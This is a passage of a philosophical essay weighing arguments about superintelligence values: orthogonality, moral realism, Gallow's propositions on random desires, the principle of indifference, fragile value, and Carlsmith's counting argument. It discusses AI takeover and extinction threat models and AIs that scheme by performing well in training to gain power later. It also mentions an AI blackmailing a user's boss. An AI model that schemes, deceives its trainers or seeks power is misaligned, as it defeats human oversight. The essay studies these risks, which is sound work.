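If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful, because generally intelligent beings can think about their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask himself whether to continue. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, it's hard to see how the AI becomes dangerous, since a chess program can play superbly without representing anything beyond the board.

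The usual response is that a smarter chess program would look beyond the board, at its power supply for instance. Müller and Cannon say that looking beyond the board takes general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It can supposedly work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They can find no principled reason why its thinking should stop there.

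The general isn't a very good example for them, though. She is willing to give up the battle because she wants to win the war, and in the story she doesn't ask whether the war is worth winning. All her flexibility serves one aim, which is what Bostrom would expect of a superintelligent Go player.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by going through four ways, which Müller and Cannon had listed themselves, in which a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal:

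- It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can do any thinking that we can.
- It can reflect but doesn't. He expects it to think constantly about its instrumental goals, and leaves open how often it would question its final ones. That may depend on how people design it.
- It reflects and keeps its goal. He thinks this is what would normally happen, apart from cases involving threats or bargains, because a paperclip maximizer would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it led to.
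- It adopts a better goal but goes on acting on the old one. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve.

In discussing the thoughts that never occur to the Go player, Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it's true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing so. It can also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, other things being equal. The claim may well be true if the term means "breaks the Ten Commandments", and the machine will then believe it without caring about it.

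This is convincing as long as "better" has no meaning beyond what some agent happens to want. Häggström recognizes that he is assuming this. For him to be wrong, moral facts would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and anyone who learned them would have to act on them. He calls these conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that it can't. Müller and Cannon had made a similar complaint, noting that defenders of the risk argument could reply that no goal is better than any other, or that an AI could see what is right and not be moved by it, but that they would need to argue for either claim.

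So the dilemma raises the questions about moral discovery and motivation again. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it. He also reports Armstrong's suggestion that the truth may lie between orthogonality, which suggests that an AI's goals could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order, which suggests that they could settle in only one place. If there are a few dozen such places, designers couldn't freely choose a superintelligence's goals, but they could try to start it near a good one.

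### Values that grow up with knowledge

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues from evolution rather than from moral facts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* starts from the premise that living things have to keep themselves alive, and that natural selection removes those that pursue the wrong things. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Its eyes pick out food and danger and largely ignore the rest. An animal's values therefore shape what it perceives, rather than being applied afterward to a neutral picture of the world.

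Heylighen thinks any intelligence that works in the real world needs values to tell it what to ignore, because it can't examine everything that might turn out to be relevant. This is known as the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, more than any computer could check, and the real world has even more possibilities. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and how its remedies for one would affect the others. Heylighen concludes that a machine that tested every step against a single goal would never make progress.

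Chess is a problem for this conclusion. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, plays at a superhuman level without checking 10^88 games. It learned which moves are worth considering by playing against itself. Its only goal was to win, which shows that a system can acquire a sense of relevance without human values. The real world is much harder than chess, so a paperclip maximizer might not be able to do the same. Armstrong cites computable relatives of AIXI that work with any goal, but they are too impractical to settle a question about real machines.

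Evolved organisms are also a poor model because, if anything, they show that each kind of intelligence, such as a tiger's, comes with its own values. In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, Bostrom allows that an intelligent social species might share our loyalty to the group and resentment of free-riders, but he doesn't extend this to artificial minds. One might hope that social life pushes everyone towards similar values. *Against Coercion* (2026) lists an evolutionary route of this kind, alongside moral realism, as one of two ways an AI might come to share human morality of its own accord. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a talk by Beren Millidge, is doubtful even about animals. He thinks evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

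Heylighen himself insists that AIs are unlike organisms. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't have to keep themselves alive, so on his account they have no drives of their own, only "acquired preferences". He finds this reassuring, since a system that never had to compete for food or mates has no instinct to dominate. But in animals the struggle to survive tied knowledge to values, so he needs something else to connect the two in language models.

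Heylighen's answer is that an AI would learn human values from human writing. A language model learns to predict text, and because people mostly write things their readers will find acceptable, its predictions tend to be acceptable too. It is far more likely to continue "Killing innocent people is" with "evil" than with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen says there is zero probability that a model asked how to maximize paperclip production would propose using human flesh. Developers then strengthen the effect by rewarding answers that people approve of.

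This argument has some merit, and it's a better reason for optimism than anything about bacteria or bats. But Heylighen makes acquiring human values sound too easy. He thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, though crime novels are full of them. A model that predicts text well has to be able to predict what villains say and do. He also worries that an AI trying to save its user's job might blackmail the user's boss with something incriminating, and he recommends guardrails to prevent this. If decent behaviour came so naturally to these systems, they wouldn't need guardrails. Researchers would need to measure how closely the systems' values resemble ours.

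Heylighen accepts that his argument would not apply to AIs made differently. He warns that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, and might compete with us for electricity. Dung objects more generally that arguments based on intelligence and moral reasoning depending on each other rest on a misunderstanding of the orthogonality thesis.

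### Correct values may not be kind ones

Even if one of the realist arguments works and superintelligences converge on the correct values, the result might still not be good for people. The 2015 essay *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) argues that an agent will want knowledge whatever else it wants, and that in trying to understand the universe it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changes all its desires. We might be completely irrelevant to such a God, though we tend to assume it would care about us.

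The same essay argues that trying to make a superintelligence friendly could make us worse off than leaving it alone. To be reliably friendly, an AI would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have hopes that come to nothing and relationships that go badly. That would make it the sort of rational agent whose values might converge with those of other rational agents, and so it might eventually decide that we don't matter.

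Even without a God, a superintelligence that acted on the correct morality might wipe us out. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the optimum, so we would all die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it and add that it might not involve harming anyone. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us is objectively good, then we should be killed. That is consistent, but it would still be a catastrophe if we all died, even for good moral reasons.

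This is less of a problem for Petersen's AI, because it takes our goals into account from the start. But it takes all creatures' goals into account, and animals such as chickens far outnumber people, so their goals could outweigh ours.

### What each route needs

Every route to a benign future therefore needs the AI's eventual values to leave room for humans. The other premises vary:

| Route | What has to be true | What critics mainly contest |
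|---|---|---|
| Moral discovery | Moral facts exist, intelligence is enough to find them, and finding them changes what an agent does | That intelligence is enough, and that the discovery would motivate |
| Learning a complicated goal | The AI treats its goal as unsettled, and settles it by way of its designers' goals and then everyone's | That it would count other people's aims as part of its own |
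| Reflection | An AI able to escape our control would also question its final goals, and improve them | That questioning a final goal gives an agent any reason to drop it |
| Human text | The AI absorbs human values from what people write, and still acts on them once it is superintelligent | That good values in the text lead to good behaviour, and that developers will go on building AIs this way |

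Petersen finds each of his premises plausible, but because each extra premise lowers the odds, he gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He thinks that is high enough to affect how much money we should spend on the danger, but low enough that we should proceed very carefully.

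## The case that unknown values favour no future

Some people doubt that anyone can say whether a superintelligence would want human happiness, paperclips or something else. They argue that if we know nothing about its values, we have no more reason to expect a terrible future than a good one.

Goertzel comes close to this view. As well as complaining that people treat possible disasters as likely ones, he notes that Bostrom's book has no chapter asking whether utopia is the default outcome, though he thinks someone could argue for utopia just as colourfully as for doom and with as much reason. Even if an AI is indifferent to us, he says, we can't tell whether it will harm us. It might find some playground that humans can't detect and leave us alone, and we can no more judge the odds of that than ants can judge whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their colonies. (Ants are an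 odd choice for an optimist, since settlers do destroy the colonies they build on, though ants in general have survived us easily.)

Goertzel is right that a vivid story about doom isn't evidence that doom is likely, but a matching story about utopia doesn't make the two equally likely. You can tell a story in which you win the lottery tomorrow and another in which you don't, but the second outcome is far more likely.

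### For every goal, its opposite

The argument is more convincing when it pairs goals instead of stories. For any goal that makes an agent prefer outcome A to outcome B, an opposite goal would make it prefer B to A by just as much. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would prefer a world with a million of them to a world with none, and an agent that wants as few as possible would prefer the reverse. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think either goal in any such pair is more likely than the other. We should therefore think the agent is as likely to prefer A as B, even if people flourish in A and are extinct in B.

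Matching each goal with its opposite also avoids a problem with counting goals. Infinitely many possible goals favour A and infinitely many favour B, so counting them doesn't show which kind is more likely. Similarly, infinitely many whole numbers end in 7 and infinitely many don't, but that doesn't make it an even bet that the next number plate you see will end in 7.

### Gallow's propositions

Gallow makes the argument precise by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every world. He proves five propositions about her. The first two are about what she could prefer, and the other three are about what she is likely to prefer or choose.

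His first proposition is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational and infinitely many make the second more rational. If the consequences of acts A and B differ, A must make some set of worlds more likely than B does. Say A gives a 60% chance of a world in that set and B gives a 40% chance, and Sia likes each of those worlds to degree 10 and every other world to degree 0. A's expected utility is 6 and B's is 4, so she prefers A. Any two numbers could replace 10 and 0 as long as the first is larger, so infinitely many desires make her prefer A. Swapping the two numbers each time gives infinitely many that make her prefer B.

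The second proposition is about preferring one act to *all* the others. Whether that is possible depends on how much detail the description of a world includes. A vending machine might have a button for each snack and another that delivers one at random. If you care only about which snack you get, the random button can't be better than every other button, because the button for your favourite is at least as good. It can be if you also enjoy surprises. Gallow calls a decision "small world" when more than one act could lead to the same world, as when a world is just a snack, and "grand world" when worlds include enough detail that no two acts could lead to the same one. He proves that in a grand-world decision, for any act, infinitely many possible desires make it the single best one.

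He thinks real choices are grand-world ones. Suppose Sia mainly wants to calculate digits of pi and has to decide whether to stop to turn humanity into something more useful. We shouldn't rule out that she would rather keep calculating.

The third proposition is that if Sia's desires are drawn at random, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A in any one-off decision. This holds under Gallow's three assumptions: how strongly Sia desires a world has the same expected value for every world, is distributed symmetrically around that value, and is independent from one world to another.

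For example, suppose act A gives people a 70% chance of flourishing, a 20% chance of surviving without a say and a 10% chance of extinction. Act B gives them chances of 10%, 20% and 70%. (This is a small-world decision, but the third proposition covers both kinds.) The chance of surviving without a say is the same either way, so it cancels out, and Sia prefers A exactly when

0.6 × *D*(flourishing) > 0.6 × *D*(extinction)

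She prefers A if she prefers the world where people flourish to the one where they are extinct. Under Gallow's assumptions, there is an even chance that she does. He shows that the odds remain even for any probabilities and any finite number of worlds.

With three or more acts, an even chance of beating each alternative doesn't guarantee each act an equal chance of being chosen, but Gallow can still derive a minimum. In a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any given one. If only one of four acts leaves people alive and free, she has at least a 1 in 8 chance of choosing it. The true chance could be much higher, but this minimum is too low to be reassuring.

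Gallow uses these results against Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the "default outcome". He doesn't conclude that a superintelligence would be safe. In his view, we can't easily identify dangers like this from an armchair, and researchers need to investigate what desires future AIs are likely to have. (He also studies sequences of choices, where he finds that random desires do favour some kinds of act over others.)

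### Similar worlds

The third assumption, independence, is the hardest to believe. If it holds, we could know that Sia would be delighted by a world with a trillion paperclips and still have no evidence about how she would feel about the same world with one clip an inch further to the left. Almost no goal that anyone has described works like that. Gallow himself suggests that Sia might want to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon, but an agent with that desire would presumably prefer almost any world with the symbol to almost any world without it.

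The third proposition can hold even without independence. Suppose that every possible pattern of desires is as likely as its opposite, which reverses each of Sia's likes and dislikes but keeps their strength. If Sia prefers A to B by some amount under one pattern, she prefers B to A by the same amount under the opposite one. She is therefore as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, however closely her desires about similar worlds are connected.

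Without independence or some such replacement, the odds needn't be even. Suppose Sia's desires have to follow one of three equally likely patterns:

| | People flourish | People are extinct |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Second pattern | 0 | −1 |
| Third pattern | −1 | 1 |

Each world has an equal chance of getting 1, 0 or −1, so the first two assumptions hold. Yet in two of the three patterns, Sia prefers the world where people flourish. We would need evidence about Sia to believe in a lopsided arrangement like this, and by hypothesis we have none.

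Dependence matters more when there are many options. In the earlier example, only one of ten futures was good for people, and with independence it had a 10% chance of being Sia's favourite. But suppose the other nine are nearly identical. In each, people are extinct and machinery covers the planet, and only the machinery's colour differs. If Sia doesn't care about colour, she will value those nine almost equally. She is then in effect choosing between two options, and the good future's chance rises to nearly 50%.

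So listing more versions of catastrophe, as a pessimist might, doesn't make it more likely. But optimists can't safely treat all the bad futures as one either, because it matters which futures Sia sees as similar. She might care a great deal about the colour of the machinery and very little about whether there are any people.

We also cannot infer that half of all possible agents would choose a good future, because two agents can rank outcomes in opposite orders and still both favour one without people. A paperclip maximizer might turn us into paperclips, while an agent that wants as few paperclips as possible might get rid of us because we are the only species that makes them.

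### How to divide the possibilities

To put a probability on a good future, we need more than the odds about Sia's preferences between two acts. People who argue from ignorance usually rely on the principle of indifference. In Keynes's version, quoted in Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), alternatives are equally probable relative to what we know if we know of no reason to favour any of them. For example, if we know of no reason to expect any particular face of a six-sided die, each face has a probability of 1/6.

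But we can usually list the alternatives in more than one way. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines that she is about to take a book from her shelf, and all you know is that its cover is a single colour. The probability of red seems to be 1/2 if you list the alternatives as red and not red, but much lower if you list every colour. It isn't clear how long the list of colours should be, since you could count turquoise as a separate colour or leave it out.

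Using both methods leads to a contradiction, and so can using just one. If the probability of red is 1/2 because the cover must be red or not red, then black and blue each have a probability of 1/2 for the same reason. These three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total for all the possible colours can't be more than 1 (University of Pittsburgh teaching chapter).

The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously, because more than one way of dividing up the possibilities can look sensible. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube's side will be 1 cm or less? If we treat equal ranges of length as equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and the largest cube has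 a volume of 8, so the answer is 1/8 if we treat equal ranges of volume as equally likely.

The same thing can happen with an AI. Suppose we knew that a superintelligence would leave humanity a square of land to govern as it liked, up to 1,000 km on each side, and that we would die out if the sides were shorter than 500 km. If we treat every side length as equally likely, the probability that we die out is 1/2. If we treat every area as equally likely, it is 1/4, because a square with sides half as long has a quarter of the area. Nothing we know gives us a reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

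The classic example comes from Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. Then randomly draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than one of the triangle's sides? There are at least three answers:

- Start the chord at one corner of the triangle. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the arc opposite. That gives 1/3.
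- Choose a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it. The chord is longer if it crosses the inner half of the radius, which gives 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint is inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. That gives 1/4.

Shackel sees only two ways to save the principle. The first is to say that Bertrand's question is ambiguous and that each precise version of it has a single answer. The second is to say that the original question has one correct answer. He argues that the first can't work and that nobody has given a good reason to think the second will. E. T. Jaynes made the leading attempt at the second by looking for an answer that satisfies certain symmetries, but Shackel says that Jaynes replaced Bertrand's question with a narrower one.

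The University of Pittsburgh chapter suggests, in discussing its example of colours, that always using the finest division available only seems to solve the problem. A quantity such as length has no finest division. If we divided futures down to arrangements of atoms and gave each arrangement the same probability, the kinds of future that included a lot of arrangements would be likely. This is a counting argument, and it would need its own defence, because it isn't obvious that an agent's desires treat arrangements of atoms equally.

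Greaves thinks many philosophers have given up on the principle too quickly. If you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, any confidence in heads other than 1/2 would be arbitrary. She also points out that medical statistics commonly start from "flat" prior probabilities, so a person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing the doctor about a test result. She concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true, though nobody yet knows exactly how to state it.

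### Three futures or ten

The restriction matters for AI. Suppose we know only that a superintelligence will bring about one of three futures: people flourish and control their own fate, people survive but permanently lose control, or people go extinct. If we assign the three equal probability, extinction has a probability of 1/3, and catastrophe, which includes both extinction and permanent loss of control, has a probability of 2/3.

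Suppose that if people are extinct, the AI might turn the matter that their bodies and cities were made of into paperclips, telescopes, computers or five other things. If each of these eight uses counts as a separate future, there are ten futures in all, and people are extinct in eight. An optimist can respond by dividing up the good future, since people might flourish under one government or hundreds, on Earth or elsewhere, and so on.

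| How we divide the futures | People flourish | People survive without a say | People are extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three futures | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Extinction split into eight | 1/10 | 1/10 | 8/10 |
| Flourishing split into eight | 8/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Both split into eight | 8/17 | 1/17 | 8/17 |

The chance of extinction goes from 10% to 80% depending on which futures are described in detail, even though we know nothing more about the AI from one row to the next. People who say that unknown values make good and bad futures equally likely are using another division, one with only two possibilities. They need to explain why that division is the right one, and anyone who gets a high probability of catastrophe by counting ways for things to go wrong needs to do the same for theirs.

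Sometimes we have a good reason to assign probabilities a certain way. We treat the faces of a die as equally likely because the die is symmetrical, and we could find out how likely small cubes are by looking at how the factory sets its machines. For an AI, the corresponding evidence would be about how people build and train it, and anyone who has that evidence isn't starting from ignorance.

The number of scenarios we can imagine is a poor guide to how likely an outcome is. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that stories about destruction are easier to tell than stories about how a changed world would work, so people who speculate for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He describes existential risk from AI as a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander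 replies by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Suppose we listed a hundred things that might happen, such as the aliens studying us, converting us to their religion or buying uranium for their reactor. If only one item was "the aliens kill all humans", counting scenarios would put the risk at just 1%, and a longer list could bring it below 0.5%. Alexander objects that we have no reason to think the items are equally specific or equally likely.

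That seems right, but Alexander then adopts a rule with the same weakness. He says that someone totally uncertain whether "bloxors are greeblic" should give the claim a probability of 50%. If "greeblic" turned out to be one of three colours a bloxor might be, and we had used the same rule for the other two, our probabilities would add up to 150%.

### Even odds and no definite odds

Greaves distinguishes two ways we can fail to know what an act will lead to. If you help an old lady across the road, you will slightly delay other people. That will affect who meets whom and which children they have, and one of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. But the same thing might happen if you *don't* help her. Every story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she thinks it is harmless, because we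 ought to consider the two stories equally likely, so they cancel out when we compare the choices.

Complex cluelessness is different because the opposing arguments don't come in matching pairs, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Suppose you give money to a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. The direct benefit is clear, but saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad and that it would be good. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal probability whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

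The distinction in her paper, which isn't about AI, helps to show where the argument from unknown values applies. We have no idea whether a superintelligence would prefer an even number of stars to an odd number. Any reason to expect one preference is an equally good reason to expect the other, so even odds make sense. Whether it would leave people alive is harder to judge. We might be in its way, and our bodies and cities contain materials it could use. But its makers will presumably try to make it care about people, and they may partly succeed. These considerations aren't symmetrical, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. To apply the symmetry argument here, we would have to ignore nearly everything that people on either side have said.

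One way to represent complex cluelessness is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. You might regard every probability of catastrophe from 10% to 90% as reasonable, and decline to choose among them. This is different from thinking the probability is 50%. Suppose good news halves the odds of catastrophe. If you started at 50%, you now think catastrophe is 33% likely. If you started with the range from 10% to 90%, your range now runs from about 5% to about 82%, and you still can't say whether catastrophe is more likely than not.

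Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. In his view, someone who is completely ignorant has the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of the parts we might divide it into. If these degrees of belief were probabilities, extinction and each of its eight versions would have the same probability *p*. The eight versions have to add up to the whole, so 8*p* = *p*, and *p* must be zero. The same reasoning applies to flourishing and to survival without a say, so all the futures together would have a probability of zero instead of one. If Norton is right, it is a mistake to ask which row of the table our ignorance supports. Other philosophers disagree, and *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* defends equal probabilities against the view that ignorance should be represented by a wide interval.

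### Deciding without knowing

Cowen concludes from our inability to foresee the effects of AI that "we should take the plunge". Alexander coined the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have literally no idea what will happen". His own estimate is that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction. If not knowing an AI's values justified 95% confidence in a good future, it would equally justify 95% confidence in a catastrophe, but the two can't both be 95% likely. People can have other reasons for confidence, such as a good record with earlier inventions, but they need to defend them. Alexander points out that someone could instead cite the record of our own ancestors, in which each more intelligent species replaced the one before.

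A 50% chance that everyone dies would be alarming. About 8 billion people are alive, so it would mean 4 billion deaths on average. Reducing the chance to 49% would save 80 million lives on average.

That doesn't settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence, since a good outcome might be as wonderful as a bad one would be terrible. Let the value of never building one be 0, the value of a good future be 100, and the value of a catastrophe be −100. At even odds, building it has an expected value of 0, exactly the same as never building it. Now add the option of investigating first. Suppose an investigation costs 5, always reveals which kind of future the AI would bring about, and lets us build it only if the answer is good. The expected values are then:

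| Chance of catastrophe | Build now | Never build | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 0 | 85 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 90% | −80 | 0 | 5 |

Investigating helps most at even odds, because we are then most likely to make the wrong decision without it. If we were already almost sure of the answer, it would be a waste of money. With these numbers, investigating is the best option only when the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 95%.

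The table also covers someone who accepts the whole range from 10% to 90%. If the only options are to build now and never to build, which is better depends on the probability within that range. Greaves considers three rules for such cases. Under a liberal rule, you may do anything unless some other option is better on *every* probability in your range, so you may either build or refrain. Under a restrictive rule, you may do something only if no other option is better on *any* of them, so you may do neither. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether you may build, and also whether you may refrain. She thinks this last rule is the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But if investigating is also an option, it is best on every probability in the range, so all three rules permit it.

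This result depends on a perfect investigation. Suppose it gives the right answer only 70% of the time. At even odds, it is still worth the cost. We would build a good AI 35% of the time and a catastrophic one 15% of the time, for an expected value of 35 − 15 − 5, or 15. But if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a warning from such an unreliable test wouldn't be enough to stop us building, and if the chance is 90%, an all-clear wouldn't be enough to persuade us to build. In either case, we might as well save the money. So for someone who can't narrow the range of probabilities any further, the best choice again depends on which probability she uses.

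## The case that most possible values lead to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good future needs many things at once, that nearly every goal leaves out at least one of them, and that a powerful agent sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out. They don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want, but if their argument is right, someone who knows nothing about its values should still be almost certain that those values lead somewhere terrible. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), a guide to their book and its critics, compares this to being confident that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which ticket will win.

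### What a good future needs

The idea that a good future has many essential parts comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except that it never gets bored. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that valued everything we value except conscious experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

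Each of these minds gets almost everything right, but Yudkowsky thinks each would create a future with almost no value. He accepts that we could lose some of our values without ruining everything, but thinks several are essential. His standard for catastrophe is wider than extinction or loss of control. The book makes the stronger prediction that everyone would die.

People often reply that this is parochial, and that a galaxy full of beings unlike us might be wonderful in ways we can't appreciate. Yudkowsky says he would be delighted with such a galaxy, but that we'd get it only if things went right. Wanting a universe of varied and surprising minds is itself a human value, and he thinks valuable things appear only because some agent that values them works to create them. That seems too strong, because value can arise without anybody aiming at it. Natural selection has no values, yet it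 produced creatures that love their children and enjoy music. Yudkowsky regards this as close to a miracle, so he presumably wouldn't count on it happening again.

Yudkowsky also argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Suppose an agent will eat out in the same town for 1,000 nights and cares only about how good the food is. It might spend 50 nights trying restaurants and the other 950 eating the best dish it found. A person would be sick of that dish within a month, because people want novelty for its own sake. If restaurants kept opening and closing, the agent would have to keep exploring, so an AI in a fast-changing world might keep something like curiosity, but only for as long as exploring served its other goals.

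Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to destroy us because it wouldn't care about us and would have other uses for the same matter and energy. Indifference alone needn't lead an agent to destroy something. Their book describes intelligent birds who feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, much as we feel that murder is wrong. We have nothing against prime numbers, but we make no effort to ensure that our houses contain a prime number of pebbles. They think a superintelligence would be equally uninterested in happy humans, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes our extinction as a side effect.

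The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* adds two claims. The first is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI that wanted something we provide, such as conversation, could build a better source of it. The second is that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. The argument depends on the second claim because an AI that had a star's energy and cared about us slightly could keep us comfortable with a negligible fraction of that energy.

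### Ten features

Some invented numbers show how the essential parts combine. Suppose a good future needs *n* features, such as friendship, honesty, novelty and conscious experience. Suppose also that an AI's goal includes each feature with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it includes all of them is then *p*^*n*:

| Chance of including each feature | All 10 features | All 100 features |
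|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1 in 10^30 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

An AI with a 90% chance of getting each feature right will probably miss at least one of ten, and will almost certainly miss at least one of a hundred.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the features are independent, so that finding out the AI cared about friendship would make you no more confident that it cared about honesty. That would be odd if it had learned about both from the same human writing. Suppose instead there is an 80% chance that training makes the AI care about whatever people care about, and so gives it every feature. In the other 20% of cases, training fails and the AI has an independent 50% chance of getting each feature. Each feature still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of getting all ten is now 80% instead of 35%, and it is still 80% with a hundred features.

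Dependence between the features can also lower the chance that an AI gets all ten. If every AI missed exactly one feature, and each feature was equally likely to be the missing one, an AI would still have a 90% chance of getting any given feature, but no AI would get all ten.

The number of features also depends partly on how we choose to count them. We could count novelty as one feature or split it into new music, new friends and new ideas. If the features are independent, each extra one lowers the estimated odds of a good future unless we also raise *p*. The same problem arises when we divide up possible futures.

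A future may still be good if something is missing from it. If a good future could do without any one of its ten features, the chance of getting one would rise from 35% to 74%. Features also come in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goal differs from ours but isn't remotely catastrophic. So even if we could count the goals that differ from ours, we wouldn't know how many lead to catastrophe.

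### Goals that survive training

Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on the tasks they set, so its goals aren't picked at random. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares ignoring this to arguing that a car must be very hard to build because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. A better argument would count only the goals that an AI could still have after training.

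Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument of this kind in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, also from the supplement. An AI trained to paint your barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might instead come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from you. Most likely it will end up with a jumble of such preferences. These all lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different outcomes once the AI is much smarter and has more options. Today's AIs are mostly helpful, but this doesn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that the drives behind this behaviour only mostly coincide with helpfulness.

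Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out a more exact version. It concerns "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. It goes like this:

1. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. If it does well and isn't a schemer, it must want something fairly specific, such as the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
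2. A schemer can want almost anything, provided it cares about the long run. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, it has the same reason to collect coins now, which is that its developers will then leave its goal alone and it can pursue that goal later.
3. So there are many more possible schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

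The argument assumes that an AI can protect its goal from training by scheming. If training kept changing the goal no matter how well the AI behaved, the AI would have much less reason to pretend.

Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the "strict" counting argument, and doesn't rely on it. The step would make sense if training were equally likely to produce each AI that scores well, but training may favour one *kind* of AI over another. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat at a Mexican restaurant.

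A huge numerical advantage for schemer-like goals may also be easy to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 of them for every other goal. If each step of training can cut the remaining goals in half, 100 steps are enough to offset that advantage, and he understands that training a very large model may take more than a million. But a step can rule out a goal only if that goal affects the score. A perfect schemer would score exactly as well as an honest AI, so even a million steps wouldn't separate them. Carlsmith hopes that real schemers would score a little worse, since they have to put effort into working out when to pretend.

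Carlsmith takes a "hazy" version of the argument more seriously. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still do well in training, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training won't produce one. The number of goals still matters here, because an AI might also behave well to get pay rises for the staff who built it, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that much weight, since it is just one peculiar goal. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. Overall, he estimates a chance of about 25% that training a somewhat better-than-human AI with current basic methods would produce a schemer, provided the AI has coherent goals and understands its situation.

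### The same argument about memorising

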